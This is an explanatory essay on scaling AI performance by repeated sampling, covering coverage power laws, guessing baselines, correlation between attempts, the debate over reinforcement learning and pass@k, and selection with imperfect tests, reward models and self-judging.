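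When the researchers plotted coverage against the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale, the curves for models from the same family were S-shaped, had about the same slope, and differed mainly in horizontal position. Within a family, then, using a larger model was roughly equivalent to multiplying the number of attempts by a fixed factor. This makes it easier for the weaker model to keep up than in the bell-curve case, where the factor keeps growing.

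The scores themselves are now history. The 43% that was the best single-attempt result on SWE-bench Lite in 2024 is far below what current models can do. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) describes leaderboards, including the SWE-bench family, on which the top models have become hard to tell apart. The lasting contribution of the 2024 work is the shape of the curves. Brown and colleagues found that most of them fit the formula

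coverage ≈ exp(a × k^b)

where k is the number of attempts and a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. The fit was less exact than the corresponding laws for training, and it was poor for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Lean problems.

### Where the power law comes from

When coverage is high, the formula implies that the share of unsolved problems shrinks as a power of k. This is puzzling because the chance of failure on any single problem shrinks exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this with the Pythia models on 128 MATH problems. The chance of failure fell exponentially on each problem, but the average over all of them followed a power law.

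They explain this by the many problems with very small success rates that a set can contain. After k attempts, a model has probably solved the problems whose success rate p is well above 1/k, but not those whose p is well below it. The unsolved share is therefore close to the share of problems with p below 1/k. If the share of problems with p below any small number x is proportional to x^b, where b is now positive, the unsolved share is proportional to (1/k)^b, which is k^(−b).

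The exact calculation takes only a few more steps. For small p, the chance of k failures, (1 − p)^k, is almost equal to e^(−pk). Let the density of problems near p = 0 be C × p^(b − 1), which is the same assumption in a different form. The unsolved share is the average of e^(−pk) over all problems, and for large k only the problems near zero contribute:

unsolved share ≈ ∫ C × p^(b − 1) × e^(−pk) dp = C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

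Here Γ is the gamma function, whose value is constant for a given b. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions, namely that if the unsolved share follows a power law, the density of problems near zero must have this form.

If b = 0.5 and the share of problems with a success rate p below x is exactly √x, the average success rate is one in three. But 10% of the problems have a success rate below 1%, and by the formula, 8.9% are still unsolved after a hundred attempts. If every problem had a success rate of one in three, a hundred attempts would leave practically none unsolved.

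Levi (2025), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, reaches the same kind of law from another direction. In Levi's model, an AI system has memorised a fraction A of all the answers but sometimes fails to retrieve them, and the chance of failure varies from one problem to the next according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For many attempts this gives

coverage ≈ A × (1 − c × k^(−β))

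where c is a constant and β describes how many very hard problems there are. Fitted to three of the models that Brown and colleagues had tested on MATH, β came out at about 0.35 and A at between 93% and 100%. With β = 0.35, each tenfold increase in attempts removes a little more than half of the solvable problems that remain.

This partly reconciles Brown and colleagues with Naam, because the same curve can look like a dependable law or like diminishing returns. If half the problems are unsolved and all of them are solvable, the first tenfold increase in attempts leaves 22% unsolved, the second 10% and the third 4.5%. Each increase removes the same proportion of the unsolved problems, but the number of additional problems solved per hundred falls from 28 to 12 and then to less than 6.

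The ceiling A matters more for hard problems. If it is below 100%, some problems stay unsolved however many attempts are made. In data from Brown and colleagues, Singh and Singh (2026, *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*) counted 87 of 140 CodeContests problems that Llama-3-70B-Instruct never solved in 10,000 attempts. Some of these may be impossible for the model and others merely very hard, but the results so far look the same in either case. A problem with p = 0.01% has a 37% chance of staying unsolved through 10,000 attempts, yet another 50,000 would almost certainly solve it.

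A curve that fits well doesn't prove that the explanation behind it is right. Levi obtained a similar fit by assuming that the attempts are correlated, so that each new one adds less than the last, rather than that the problems differ in difficulty. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need the results for each problem, as Schaeffer and colleagues had, and not only the average.

### How much of the gain is guessing

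On some tests, a model can find the right answer without solving the problem. Answers to MATH problems are often small whole numbers or simple fractions, and a few of them recur often. *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2025) compared repeated sampling with a method that ignores the question and uses the k most common answers in the MATH training set as its k attempts.

This list beat every Pythia model. Pythia-160M's rise from 0.27% to 57% is therefore weak evidence of hidden ability. Yona and colleagues also read ten solutions in which Pythia-12B, the largest of the family, reached the correct answer, and found faulty reasoning in nine.

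Stronger models did better than the list, but by less than their coverage suggests. With a thousand attempts, Llama-3-70B-Instruct covered 97% of the problems, while the list alone covered 73%. Ten attempts by the model followed by 990 guesses from the list covered 91%, only six percentage points less than a thousand attempts by the model. On a test of factual questions, the list overtook the models once the number of attempts was large enough.

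The comparison somewhat understates the models' ability, because every guess on the list is different, while a model often repeats an answer. A model can also reach a correct answer through sound reasoning rather than luck. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to the easier GSM8K problems and judged the reasoning sound in more than 90% of them.

The objection applies to tasks with short answers that someone could list in advance, such as a number, a multiple-choice letter or the name of a country. It matters little for Lean proofs, contest programs and software repairs, which have far too many possible answers for a list of common ones to help. It therefore does little to undermine the gain on SWE-bench Lite, though any faulty repairs that passed the tests would inflate that gain.

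Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation of the power law on the Pythia models' attempts at MATH, where guessing did better than the models. That weakens one piece of evidence for the power law. The mathematics is unaffected, since it works for any collection of success rates. But the small success rates in those data may largely reflect how often a model happens to produce each common answer, so they may be weak evidence of how a capable model's success rates are spread over problems it has to reason through.

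### Predicting the curve beyond the data

Thousands of attempts take a lot of computation, so evaluators would like to make a few and calculate the results of the rest. Schaeffer and colleagues propose first estimating the distribution of success rates, then deriving the curve from it. On artificial data with a known answer, their method estimated the exponent b with about a tenth of the error of the usual method, which fits a line directly to the coverage figures. The usual method needed between a hundred and ten thousand times as much computation to reach the same accuracy.

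Singh and Singh show that such forecasts depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. In 16 attempts, a problem with p = 0.1% produces no success 98% of the time, so it is hard to distinguish from a problem with p = 0. In a thousand attempts, a model would solve the first problem 63% of the time and would never solve the second. Adding more problems to the test does not remove this difficulty. Singh and Singh constructed two collections of problems that give identical results at 64 attempts per problem, however many problems an evaluator draws from them. Past 64 attempts, the share still unsolved after k attempts falls slowly in one collection, as 1/(k + 1), and eventually falls exponentially in the other.

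They also measured the uncertainty in four cases from Brown and colleagues' data. Even with an unlimited supply of similar problems, an evaluator who knew only how many of 16 attempts succeeded on each problem could estimate the share still unsolved after a thousand attempts only to within a factor of 1.5 in the best case and more than 2,600 in the worst. With 64 attempts per problem, the uncertainty for the MATH cases shrank to about 3%. A standard forecast that assumes a beta distribution gave mixed results. In one GSM8K case, it put the unsolved share at less than an eightieth of the true value because a single unusually hard problem accounted for nearly all the failures.

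In September 2026, Singh and Singh were still using data from models released in 2024 or earlier. The leading models of 2026 solve many of the old problems on the first attempt, so a useful curve for them would need harder problems and far more expensive attempts. A published pass@8 or pass@16 score for such a model measures coverage at 8 or 16 attempts, but it doesn't show what a thousand attempts would achieve.

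## How much the attempts differ from one another

The best-of-N formula treats attempts as independent, but attempts by one model share the same weights (the numbers set during training) and usually the same prompt. A model that misreads a question in one attempt may therefore misread it in many others.

### What correlation costs

Suppose each score has one part that all the attempts share and another part of its own:

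score of attempt i = μ + σ × (√r × Z + √(1 − r) × E_i)

Z and the E_i are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Z has a single value for all the attempts, while E_i differs from one attempt to the next. Each score still has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and any two scores have correlation r, which is 0 for independent scores and 1 for identical ones. Z moves all the scores up or down together, so the best attempt is simply the one with the highest E_i. Since Z is zero on average,

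expected best = μ + σ × √(1 − r) × a_N

The gain from selection is therefore multiplied by √(1 − r). At r = 0.5, the best of a hundred attempts lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean instead of 2.51, about the same as the best of sixteen independent attempts. At the same r, ten thousand attempts are equivalent to fewer than 200 independent ones. At r = 0.9, a hundred attempts are equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

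Z stands for whatever all of the model's attempts at a particular problem have in common, such as a misunderstanding or a preferred method. A developer who measures σ across many problems or many models will overestimate the gain, because that spread includes differences that don't occur among repeated attempts at one problem. A spread measured over repeated runs on that one problem already excludes Z and needs no correction.

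On pass-or-fail tasks, the drawback is that nearly every attempt fails on some problems. If attempts at each of two problems succeed 1% of the time, 256 attempts have a 92% chance of solving each one. Suppose further training raises the success rate to 2% on one problem and lowers it to 0.01% on the other. The average success rate hardly changes, but average coverage falls from 92% to 51%.

### Where the sameness comes from

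Different models can resemble each other because developers train them on much the same text, some of it written by other models. A shared prompt also pushes answers towards the same topic and format.

Reinforcement learning, which makes successful attempts more likely, can narrow the range further. It rewards common correct solutions more often than rare ones, so the rare ones become even less likely.

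*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) attributes the loss partly to training examples. A worked solution may reach a point where several next steps look possible, then take one without explaining why. A model trained on such examples does not learn how to choose, and may rely on irrelevant cues and commit to one path too confidently. The researchers compared two versions of an artificial task, one of which removed the choices by presenting each solution backwards. The version with choices pushed the model towards overconfidence.

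### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning reduces coverage. The dispute began when Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their base models, the versions from before that training. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, with up to 128 attempts per problem on some tests and 1,024 on others. They also tested programming and questions about images.

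The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those and no others. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but had taught them no new ones. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result, because when the researchers read the base model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest school-level problems it had solved, they found sound reasoning for 24.

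In one training run with a 7-billion-parameter model, pass@1 on test problems rose from 10.2% to 25.1% in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 gained only another 3 percentage points, while pass@256 lost more than 4.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes this pattern to too much training on problems the model can already solve. Training often uses eight attempts per problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate at least one of 256 attempts would almost certainly succeed. More training on that problem can barely raise this probability, called pass@256, but it still concentrates the model's attempts on the solutions it already produces most often.

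When the researchers trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. There were no successes to reward, so the training worked by making the failed attempts less likely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes the lack of successes on such problems as the main obstacle, because there is no correct reasoning to reinforce, and proposes training on a planned sequence of problems instead.

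Chen, Zheng and colleagues also designed a method that gives more weight to problems where training can still add coverage. At 256 attempts, it matched or beat the base model on all four of their tests. On one of them, OlympiadBench, it raised pass@1 from 28.5% to 37.1%, while GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, reached 39.6%. Keeping the coverage therefore meant slightly lower single-attempt accuracy than with GRPO.

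Other replies question how general the loss is, or whether coverage is the right measure. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that the coverage curves crossed on AIME for a model with 7 billion parameters but not for one with 32 billion, and that both models gained coverage on logic puzzles. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, and argues that training encourages correct reasoning.

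Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, objects that both sides had accepted the crossings without testing whether they could be due to chance. Neighbouring points on a pass@k curve reuse the same attempts, so one chance error can shift a long stretch of the curve. Yang retested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, on 1,000 problems. All four fell behind their base models on the graph, at between 25 and 74 attempts, but only one of these crossings was statistically significant, and only narrowly. The others may still be real, because a test of this size would often miss a small loss.

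Limits on answer length can also create or hide a crossing. Base models tend to write longer answers, and the usual scoring counts an answer as wrong if the limit cuts it off. On the same problems, a trained model called DeepScaleR stayed ahead of its base model throughout when the limit was about 8,000 tokens, but the base model overtook it when the limit was about 32,000.

Yang used the longer limit and 1,060 new competition problems, and found clear crossings for two models with 1.5 billion parameters but none for two with 7 billion. The smaller models fell behind between 11 and 63 attempts, and trailed by about 2 percentage points at 128. One of them, ProRL, had been trained for an unusually long time, which some researchers had expected to solve the problem.

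Most hard problems became easier for the trained models. The loss came from the 2% to 3% of problems on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. For example, the base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all.

These results are evidence that standard reinforcement learning can reduce coverage, but they don't support the stronger claim that it teaches nothing new. The loss seems to come from a few problems and depends on how the developer trains the model. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly describes the training as mostly sharpening what a model can already do, but possibly adding new abilities near the edge of its competence.

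### Training that tries to keep coverage

Evolution strategies are an older training method that some researchers have revived for this purpose. The software makes N altered copies of a model by adding random noise to its weights. It scores every copy on the training problems, then moves the original weights towards the copies that did well:

new weights = old weights + α × average of (z_i × noise_i)

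Here α sets the size of the step, and z_i is the score of copy i relative to the other copies. Reinforcement learning makes particular answers more likely. This method instead looks for weights that still work well when changed slightly, and its supporters expect that to preserve a wider range of solutions.

Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, tested evolution strategies on models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. With up to 128 attempts, the base model never overtook the evolved one. On three tests, the evolved version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 84 problems that the base model never solved and failed 24 that the base model had solved. A version trained with reinforcement learning gained 52 and lost 106. However, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, Hayes and colleagues compared models they had trained themselves with models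 that other groups had published, so the training method may not be the only difference. They work at Cognizant, which adds in a post also titled *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) that evolution strategies were not strictly better for every model and test.

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran both methods themselves with equal computation in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*. The table gives average scores in percent. The last row covers four mathematics tests, and the other rows cover six mixed tests.

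| Model | Pass@1: base | Pass@1: GRPO | Pass@1: evolution | Pass@32: base | Pass@32: GRPO | Pass@32: evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

GRPO always scored higher than evolution strategies with one attempt and lower with 32. The differences are mostly small, and for Qwen2.5-7B the model trained with evolution strategies had a slightly lower pass@1 than the base model. Guessing also affects the mixed tests, because two of the six are multiple-choice. With four options and 32 attempts, random guessing would find the right answer 99.99% of the time, so higher coverage on those tests may only mean more varied guesses. Without them, the lead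 of evolution strategies over GRPO for Llama-3.2-3B falls from 3.4 points to 2.7.

Combining the methods may offer a better compromise. When Ba and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model first with evolution strategies and then with GRPO, it reached 52.3% with one attempt and 79.2% with 32. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) still uses reinforcement learning, but rewards groups of attempts that contain a success. It reports more varied outputs. All these models are small by the standards of 2026, so the results may not hold for the leading ones.

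### Different models often make the same mistakes

Using several models should help if one tends to succeed where another fails. Suppose one of two models solves a certain problem 20% of the time and the other never does, and the user does not know which is which. If the user has ten attempts and gives them all to one model chosen at random, the chance that at least one succeeds is 45%. Giving five to each model raises that chance to 67%. If both models fail on the same problems, splitting the attempts gains nothing.

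*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a separate collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

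Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong options seem plausible to anyone, or because a mistake in the answer key marks the same correct answer wrong for several models. The measure also matters more for voting than for coverage, because coverage depends on how often one model is right when another is wrong.

A hiring simulation in the same work comes closer to measuring coverage. Each of 20 employers interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. If the rankings had been unrelated, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview, but about 20% received none. This may be partly because some applicants were less suitable. Even so, 20 rankings gave an applicant far fewer than 20 independent chances.

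Models often give similar answers even to open-ended requests, which have no single correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 such requests, 50 times each, and measured how close the answers were in meaning on a scale where 1 is identical. In 79% of cases, answers by the same model had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers by different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

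*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reports that two answers to the same request typically score about 0.7 for similarity even when they express different ideas. A score of 0.8 is therefore weaker evidence of repetition than it seems, although pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. In a new sample from 15 models, 80.5% of metaphors for time included a river, but the answers also contained 36 other images. More attempts can produce those rarer ideas, but most will repeat the common one. Neither research team had a reliable human comparison, and people might also choose a river.

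### Making attempts more varied

Raising the temperature is an easy way to make attempts differ more, but it has limits. Yue and colleagues raised it for a trained model until its output was as unpredictable as the base model's. Coverage improved slightly but still fell short of the base model's. The base model did worse at temperatures above 1.0 because its text became less coherent. Jiang and colleagues raised the temperature as high as 2.0, using a method called min-p to filter out unlikely words, and 61% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

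Rewording the prompt changes more, at least on the surface. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues tried five new wordings of their request for a metaphor on 12 topics. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled one measure of how widely the answers varied. The most common idea made up about 35% of the answers that could be classified, down from 48%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The researchers did not test whether the answers were better.

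When attempts can exchange results, as in a team of agents, keeping groups apart may stop them from settling on one approach too early. In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, Lazer and Friedman (2007) simulated agents that searched for solutions to a complex problem and copied more successful neighbours. Well-connected groups improved faster at first, but sparsely connected ones eventually found better solutions because they kept different approaches going for longer. However, in *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012), an experiment with human participants, the better-connected groups did better. Separating groups, as OpenAI did for part of its Navier–Stokes run, may therefore help, but not reliably.

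## Picking the winner with imperfect tests and judges

However varied the attempts are, the user gets only the one the checker picks. An imperfect checker can pick a wrong attempt over a correct one, and making more attempts does not always fix this.

### Tests that let wrong results through

Suppose that a correct attempt passes a test with probability t and a wrong one passes with probability f, the false-positive rate. If each attempt is correct with probability p, it is correct and passes with probability pt, and it is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)f. The chance that an accepted attempt is correct is therefore

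pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula, so a longer search does not make an accepted attempt more trustworthy.

If a set of tests passes every correct program and 1% of wrong ones (t = 1, f = 1%), an accepted program is correct 50% of the time when p = 1%, but only 9% of the time when p = 0.1%. At p = 1%, a hundred attempts include a correct program 63% of the time, but a user who keeps the first one that passes gets a correct program only 44% of the time. With a thousand attempts, coverage is almost 100% but the user's success rate is still only 50%, so the selection gap grows from about 20 percentage points to about 50.

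Harder problems therefore need stricter tests. For 90% of accepted programs to be correct, f must be at most 1.2% if p = 10%, 0.11% if p = 1%, and 0.011% if p = 0.1%. This is a problem for the scaling view, because people have most reason to make thousands of attempts when p is very small.

A stricter test can be worth using even if it also rejects good work. Suppose a new set of tests passes only half of the correct programs but lets through 0.1% of wrong ones instead of 1%. At p = 1%, 83% of accepted programs are correct, up from 50%. The search takes longer, with an average of about 167 attempts before something passes instead of 50. Adding a second test of a different kind also helps, though usually less than multiplying the two false-positive rates would suggest, because a program that fails only on unusual inputs may pass both tests.

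Stroebl and colleagues measured how often ordinary unit tests accept wrong programs. They used HumanEval, the 164 problems from the original Codex experiments, and MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks. Each model wrote at least 50 programs per task, and the original tests checked them. The researchers then ran the passing programs against HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the same tasks, and counted a program as correct only if it passed those too.

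The weaker a model was on a single attempt, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. This relationship was nearly linear across several model families, and many of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. The formula predicts the direction of the relationship, since a lower p means that a larger share of passing programs are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models also write more fragile programs, which would raise f as well. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found the same link between accuracy and false positives on both test sets and on CodeContests. But a minority of tasks with poor tests caused much of the effect, so better tests for those tasks alone would raise the ceiling considerably.

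In a second experiment, models made 200 attempts at each HumanEval task. They earned one point for a correct program and nothing if no program passed the tests. The penalty for a wrong program that passed ranged from zero to eight points. With a four-point penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. With smaller penalties, the Code Llama models could use many more attempts, because their false positives increased more slowly. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain this difference between the families.

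The optimum is this low because a set of tasks mixes easy and hard ones, even though the number of attempts in the formula doesn't affect whether an accepted program is correct. Suppose attempts succeed 50% of the time on half the tasks and 0.1% of the time on the rest, with t = 1, f = 1% and a penalty of four points. The best choice is then four attempts per task, which solve most of the easy tasks and rarely produce an accepted program on the hard ones. With 500 attempts, nearly every hard task also yields an accepted program, 91% of those programs are wrong, and the user loses 1.3 points per task on average. Someone who doesn't know how hard a task is should therefore trust a program less if it took many attempts to find one that passed.

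### Scores that only partly track quality

Many checkers give a score instead of a verdict. Let ρ be the correlation between the score and true quality, which is 1 for a perfect score and 0 for a useless one. If quality and score together follow a normal distribution, an attempt that scores s standard deviations above the average has an expected quality of ρ × s standard deviations above the average. The top score among N attempts lies a_N standard deviations up, so selection by that score brings

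expected true gain = ρ × σ × a_N

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality. At ρ = 0.5, the best-scored of a hundred attempts is 1.25 standard deviations better than average, which is what a perfect choice from only six attempts would achieve. Matching a perfect choice from a hundred takes about two million attempts. At ρ = 0.9, a hundred attempts are worth about fifty under perfect scoring, and a little over two hundred are enough to match a perfect choice from a hundred.

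Improving the checker can therefore be a better use of resources than making more attempts. With a hundred attempts, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.6 adds as much quality as increasing the attempts to about 450.

The winning score also tends to overstate the winner's quality. Even if a checker scores programs too high as often as too low, the ones it scores too high are more likely to come first. Suppose a model's programs have an average quality of 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the checker's random errors reduce ρ to 0.5. The scores then have a standard deviation of 20. The highest of a hundred scores is about 100 on average, but the program that earned it has an expected quality of only about 63. With a perfect checker, the winner's expected quality would be about 75.

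This is the winner's curse. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that in business decisions, the option with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than estimated, even when every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages 0.85, all of it error. With 30 such options, it averages about 2.

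The curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, if the true values of the three options lie one standard deviation of error apart, the average disappointment falls to 0.54 and the best option gets the highest estimate 73% of the time. If they lie three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. The original paper reported an average disappointment of only 0.22 in the first case because of a mistake in its simulation.

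Smith and Winkler's remedy, which Muehlhauser (2011) explains in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, is to move each estimate towards what was plausible beforehand, and to move noisier estimates further. With normal errors of standard deviation τ,

adjusted score = average + (score − average) × σ² / (σ² + τ²)

If all the scores are equally noisy, the adjustment lowers expectations but doesn't change the ranking. If some are noisier than others, the ranking can change. Take the programs with an average quality of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and suppose that one scores 60 after thorough testing, with τ = 5, and another scores 70 after a quick check, with τ = 20. The adjusted scores are 58 and 54, so the user should keep the first. The user can also retest the winner using a new test whose errors are unrelated to those of the first. The second score wasn't used to pick the winner,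 so selection has not inflated it.

### When harder selection lowers quality

If a score's errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, a poor score wastes attempts, but extra attempts never do harm. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that extra attempts can do harm in practice. They studied reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true scores. They then used that model's preferences to train smaller, imperfect copies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A language model wrote many answers to each request, a small reward model picked the one with the highest proxy score, and the large reward model gave that answer its true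 score.

As the number of answers grew, the proxy score of the winner kept rising, while its true score first rose and then fell. The curve followed

true gain = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N)

and α and β depend on the small reward model. The researchers settled on this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it in an experiment with up to 60,000. Since d grows slowly, from 1.2 for ten answers to 1.9 for a hundred and 2.9 for ten thousand, the decline is slow too. If the true score peaked at a hundred answers, the formula implies that a quarter of the gain would be gone at ten thousand and all of it at about five million.

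Reward models that were larger or had more training data reached higher true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, they did little better than chance. All these models belong to the GPT-3 generation, and a model assigned the "true" scores, so the results are a poor guide to current systems or to human judgement.

Gao and colleagues also proved that independent normal errors cannot produce such a fall when true quality is normal too, so the errors must have been of another kind. Heavy-tailed errors are one of two candidates from later theory. With enough attempts, the top score almost always comes from an enormous error, and since any attempt can have such an error, the winner is little better than one picked at random. In the simulations of *Whether or Where?*, the winner's true quality never fell with normal errors. With the most heavy-tailed errors, it began to fall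 within 512 attempts, even when the scores correlated well with quality. A higher correlation made the fall smaller.

The other candidate is that scores vary more for wrong answers than for correct ones. Correct answers may score higher on average, while a few of the many wrong ones look extremely convincing. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* gives a rough formula for the number of attempts at which the best-scored wrong answer catches up with the best-scored correct one:

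N* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for correct answers (c) and wrong ones (w). Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. The turning point then comes after about 7 attempts if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, and after about 3,000 if it is 1.25. These figures are crude because the formula uses the √(2 ln N) approximation, but they suggest that a developer would need to know the spread of the scores very accurately to predict where more attempts become harmful.

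A faulty score doesn't always lead to a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer still ranks them correctly. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, best-of-N avoids the severe collapse that can occur when developers train a model against a faulty score. Best-of-N can only return an answer the model might have written anyway, which limits the damage compared with training or a search that builds on its own winners.

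### Choosing by vote or by comparison

When no exact test exists, a user can take a vote, train a scoring model, or ask the model to judge its own attempts.

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compared a vote with a trained checker on questions where 32 attempts had produced both correct and wrong answers. When most of the attempts were correct, the vote picked a correct answer 99.1% of the time on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and 99.7% of the time on GSM8K. The checker scored 99.5% and 92.7%, which is slightly better on Countdown but worse on GSM8K. Over all the Countdown questions, including those where most attempts were wrong, the checker picked a wrong answer 3.1% of the time, compared with 24.7% for the vote. A trained checker is therefore useful mainly on questions that the model usually gets wrong, which are also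 the ones where making many attempts can help most.

One competition problem in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how a vote can fail. The task is to find the smallest possible product of three positive numbers that satisfy certain equations. Out of 128 attempts by GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, 45 gave the correct answer, 1/576, but 67 gave 576, so a vote would have chosen the wrong answer. The error came from assuming that all three numbers were greater than 1, although the problem requires only that they be positive.

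The same model also missed the mistake when it rated one of these wrong attempts separately, giving the attempt a 10 in 19 of 20 trials. When it rated the same attempt alongside three others, it gave the wrong one a 1 or 2 in 17 of 20 trials. In one of these trials, the model compared the two final answers, checked whether the numbers had to be greater than 1, and found that they did not.

Other work also favours judging attempts together. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) tested a knockout tournament among eight attempts. In each match, several model judges compared two attempts, each judge on a different aspect such as logical soundness, and the majority decided. The tournament beat voting, a reward model and separate yes-or-no approvals in 14 of the 15 combinations of three models and five tasks. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence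 Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a small trained checker that takes in all the attempts at once. With 64 attempts at mathematics problems, it improved accuracy by up to 6% over strong alternatives.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) proposes polling several different models instead of one model many times. This helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

### Why more checking stops helping

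Buvanesh and colleagues measured how well models can choose among their own attempts as they spend more computation on judging. Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B each made 128 attempts at every problem in three sets: competition mathematics, 131 programming questions and 100 puzzles. Each model then rated its own attempts repeatedly, and the attempt with the highest average rating won.

The researchers compared having the model rate attempts one at a time, in pairs with similar earlier scores, and in groups of four redrawn at random each round. Random groups, the researchers' own method, were 2 to 7 percentage points more accurate than the better of the other two on mathematics and puzzles, and about as accurate on programming. But accuracy then levelled off and, averaged over the six combinations of model and problem set, stayed 14.3 points below coverage at 128 attempts.

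To find out why, they looked at every pair of one correct and one wrong attempt at the same problem. Let m be the chance that the judging procedure puts the wrong attempt first. Averaged over all pairs, m is the ranking error, and for each pair it splits into two parts:

m = m² + m(1 − m)

The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance. If the order is a coin toss, m is 0.5 and each part is 0.25. If the wrong attempt always comes first, m is 1 and all of it is bias.

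Averaging more ratings makes the order of each pair more consistent. As ratings accumulate, m falls towards 0 if the correct attempt has the higher long-run rating and rises towards 1 if the wrong attempt does. The variance disappears in both cases, but the bias on the misjudged pairs remains. For random groups, doubling the rounds of rating from 10 to 20 reduced the variance by 19% to 28% but changed the squared bias by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error. The researchers estimate that it would make up 91% to 99% with unlimited rounds, though this depends on extending a fitted curve well beyond the data.

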